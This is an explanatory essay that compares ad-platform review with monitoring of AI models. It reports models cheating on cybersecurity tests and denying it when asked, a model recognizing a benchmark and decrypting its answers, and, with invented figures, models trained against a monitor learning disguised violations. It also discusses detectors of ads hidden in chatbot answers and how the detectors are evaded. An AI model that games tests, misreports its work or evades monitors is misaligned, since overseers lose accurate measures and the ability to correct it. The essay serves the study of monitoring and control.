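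AI models also game the tests used to evaluate them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models UK AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a test of web research and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way is a poor measure of how well the model does research. Meta's staff knew what the officials wanted to measure, whereas a model may just take the easiest route the test leaves open.

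The problem could get worse if a developer trained the monitored model by rewarding outputs that pass the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of plain violations but only 20% of disguised ones. The next table shows invented counts for the same number of outputs before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain violations | 90 | 10 |
| Disguised violations | 10 | 40 |
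| Violations the monitor flags | 83 | 17 |
| The monitor's recall | 83% | 34% |

Training has halved the number of violations, but flags have fallen by 80%, so a developer who counted only flags would greatly overestimate the improvement. Most of the remaining violations are the kind the monitor usually misses.

A model trained on a monitor's verdicts can learn to get past the monitor, much as an advertiser learns from rejected ads. The advertiser learns slowly and at some expense, while training can use millions of verdicts. The model doesn't need to want to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour gets rewarded. Meta's landing-page system used a safer arrangement, rewarding one model for summaries that led another to the correct verdict rather than to approval.

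The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor a model through its written reasoning may be fragile, and they advise developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can increase the model's control over what its written reasoning shows. However, that study looked at training in general, not at rewards based on a monitor's verdicts.

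A developer can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to check random samples, so the model never receives feedback from that monitor. A platform can check random samples too, but the advertiser learns something each time the platform acts on what it finds.

### Advertising inside chatbot answers

In some cases, ad review already involves one AI system checking another's output. Meta's software suggests AI-written versions of an ad, and Meta's classifiers then decide whether the ad may run. One worry is that a model might judge text from a similar model too leniently. Li and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence against this. When models rated whether conversations came from tests or real use, they gave nearly the same average score to text from their own model family (0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1) as to text from other families (0.52). The scores depended more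 on which model had written the text, and every judge rated one Claude model's conversations as the most like real use. Judging ads is a different task, so a platform would have to repeat the comparison with its own models.

A chatbot can also work an ad into its answer. Someone who asks about last-minute holidays might get ordinary advice with a sentence recommending a particular airline, written in the same tone as the rest. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could detect such ads. They trained seven detectors on a public collection of answers, some with ads that language models had inserted. They then had newer models write new ads for the same products in the same answers. The new ads came in four styles, since each was either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. The table shows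 the share of 1,904 ads that three of the detectors caught.

| Detector | Original ads | Newer models, original instructions | Newer models, overt and emotional | Newer models, covert and rational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best detector, which labels each word | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A detector that compares sentences | 92.6% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, which looks at which words appear | 91.4% | 72.1% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

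On the original ads, the sentence detector and the random forest seem about equally good. Changing the writer hurt the random forest much more than the sentence detector, and changing to a covert, rational style hurt both badly. The original scores gave no sign of this, which is the weakness of fixed tests described earlier. The best detector held up well, although its misses rose from about four ads to about 21.

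False alarms matter as well. Based on the published precision, the best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of answers without ads, and the random forest about 5%. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers contained ads of the original kind, about four in five of the best detector's flags would be correct, but only about one in seven of the random forest's. The random forest's false alarms are a problem because an ad blocker would ideally run on a user's own phone or laptop, where a lightweight detector like the random forest is more practical.

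The researchers played the part of the advertisers, who couldn't learn from the detectors' decisions. Real advertisers could try many wordings and keep the ones that get through, so the best detector might do worse against them. The one trying to evade detection could also be the chatbot's operator, if it sells the ads. Users would then be checking the operator's output, instead of the operator checking an advertiser's.

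Heineking and colleagues also found that detectors of the same type tended to miss the same ads. The two most similar detectors both missed about 45% of the ads that at least one of them missed. Cunningham and colleagues saw the same pattern with jailbreaks. Two separate classifiers made more similar errors than a classifier and a probe inside the chatbot did, and combining the classifier with the probe worked better than combining the two classifiers.

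### An advertiser has a motive and a market

The main objection to all these comparisons is that scammers adapt to make money and can buy services that help them, whereas a model doesn't keep the proceeds of a successful trick and has no such services to buy. Much of the earlier theory then doesn't apply, because the break-even calculations need a profit and making accounts more expensive can't deter a model that doesn't pay for them.

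If a model's failures are ordinary mistakes, they are also easier to measure than advertisers' evasions. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file isn't choosing its errors to evade the monitor. Testing the monitor on a random sample of the agent's past errors therefore gives a fair estimate of the share it will catch in future, at least until the model or its tasks change.

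But some problems remain even without a motive. False alarms still outnumber real violations when violations are rare. Training can produce disguised violations without anyone intending it, as in the invented example above. Models can also benefit from shared information without a market for it. Anthropic notes that benchmark answers leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model taking the test may find them.

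The developer's greatest advantage is that it can examine the model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so that a small separate classifier needs. In their jailbreak tests, a probe did almost as well as the better of two separate classifiers.

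A developer can also experiment on the model in ways that an ad platform can't experiment on a scammer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that researchers can alter the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, which lets them make a model treat a test more like real use and see whether its behaviour changes. A platform can make a scammer mistake a reviewer for a customer only by building a more convincing crawler. The study also found that recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it are separate, so a probe that detects one may reveal little about the others.

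Inspecting the model's internals helps less when a person is using the model to do harm. A probe can show how the model processes a request for weapons information, but not whether the person asking is a student or someone planning an attack. Experience from ad review is most useful here, because an attacker may also have a strong motive, other accounts, and advice from people who have already evaded the filter.
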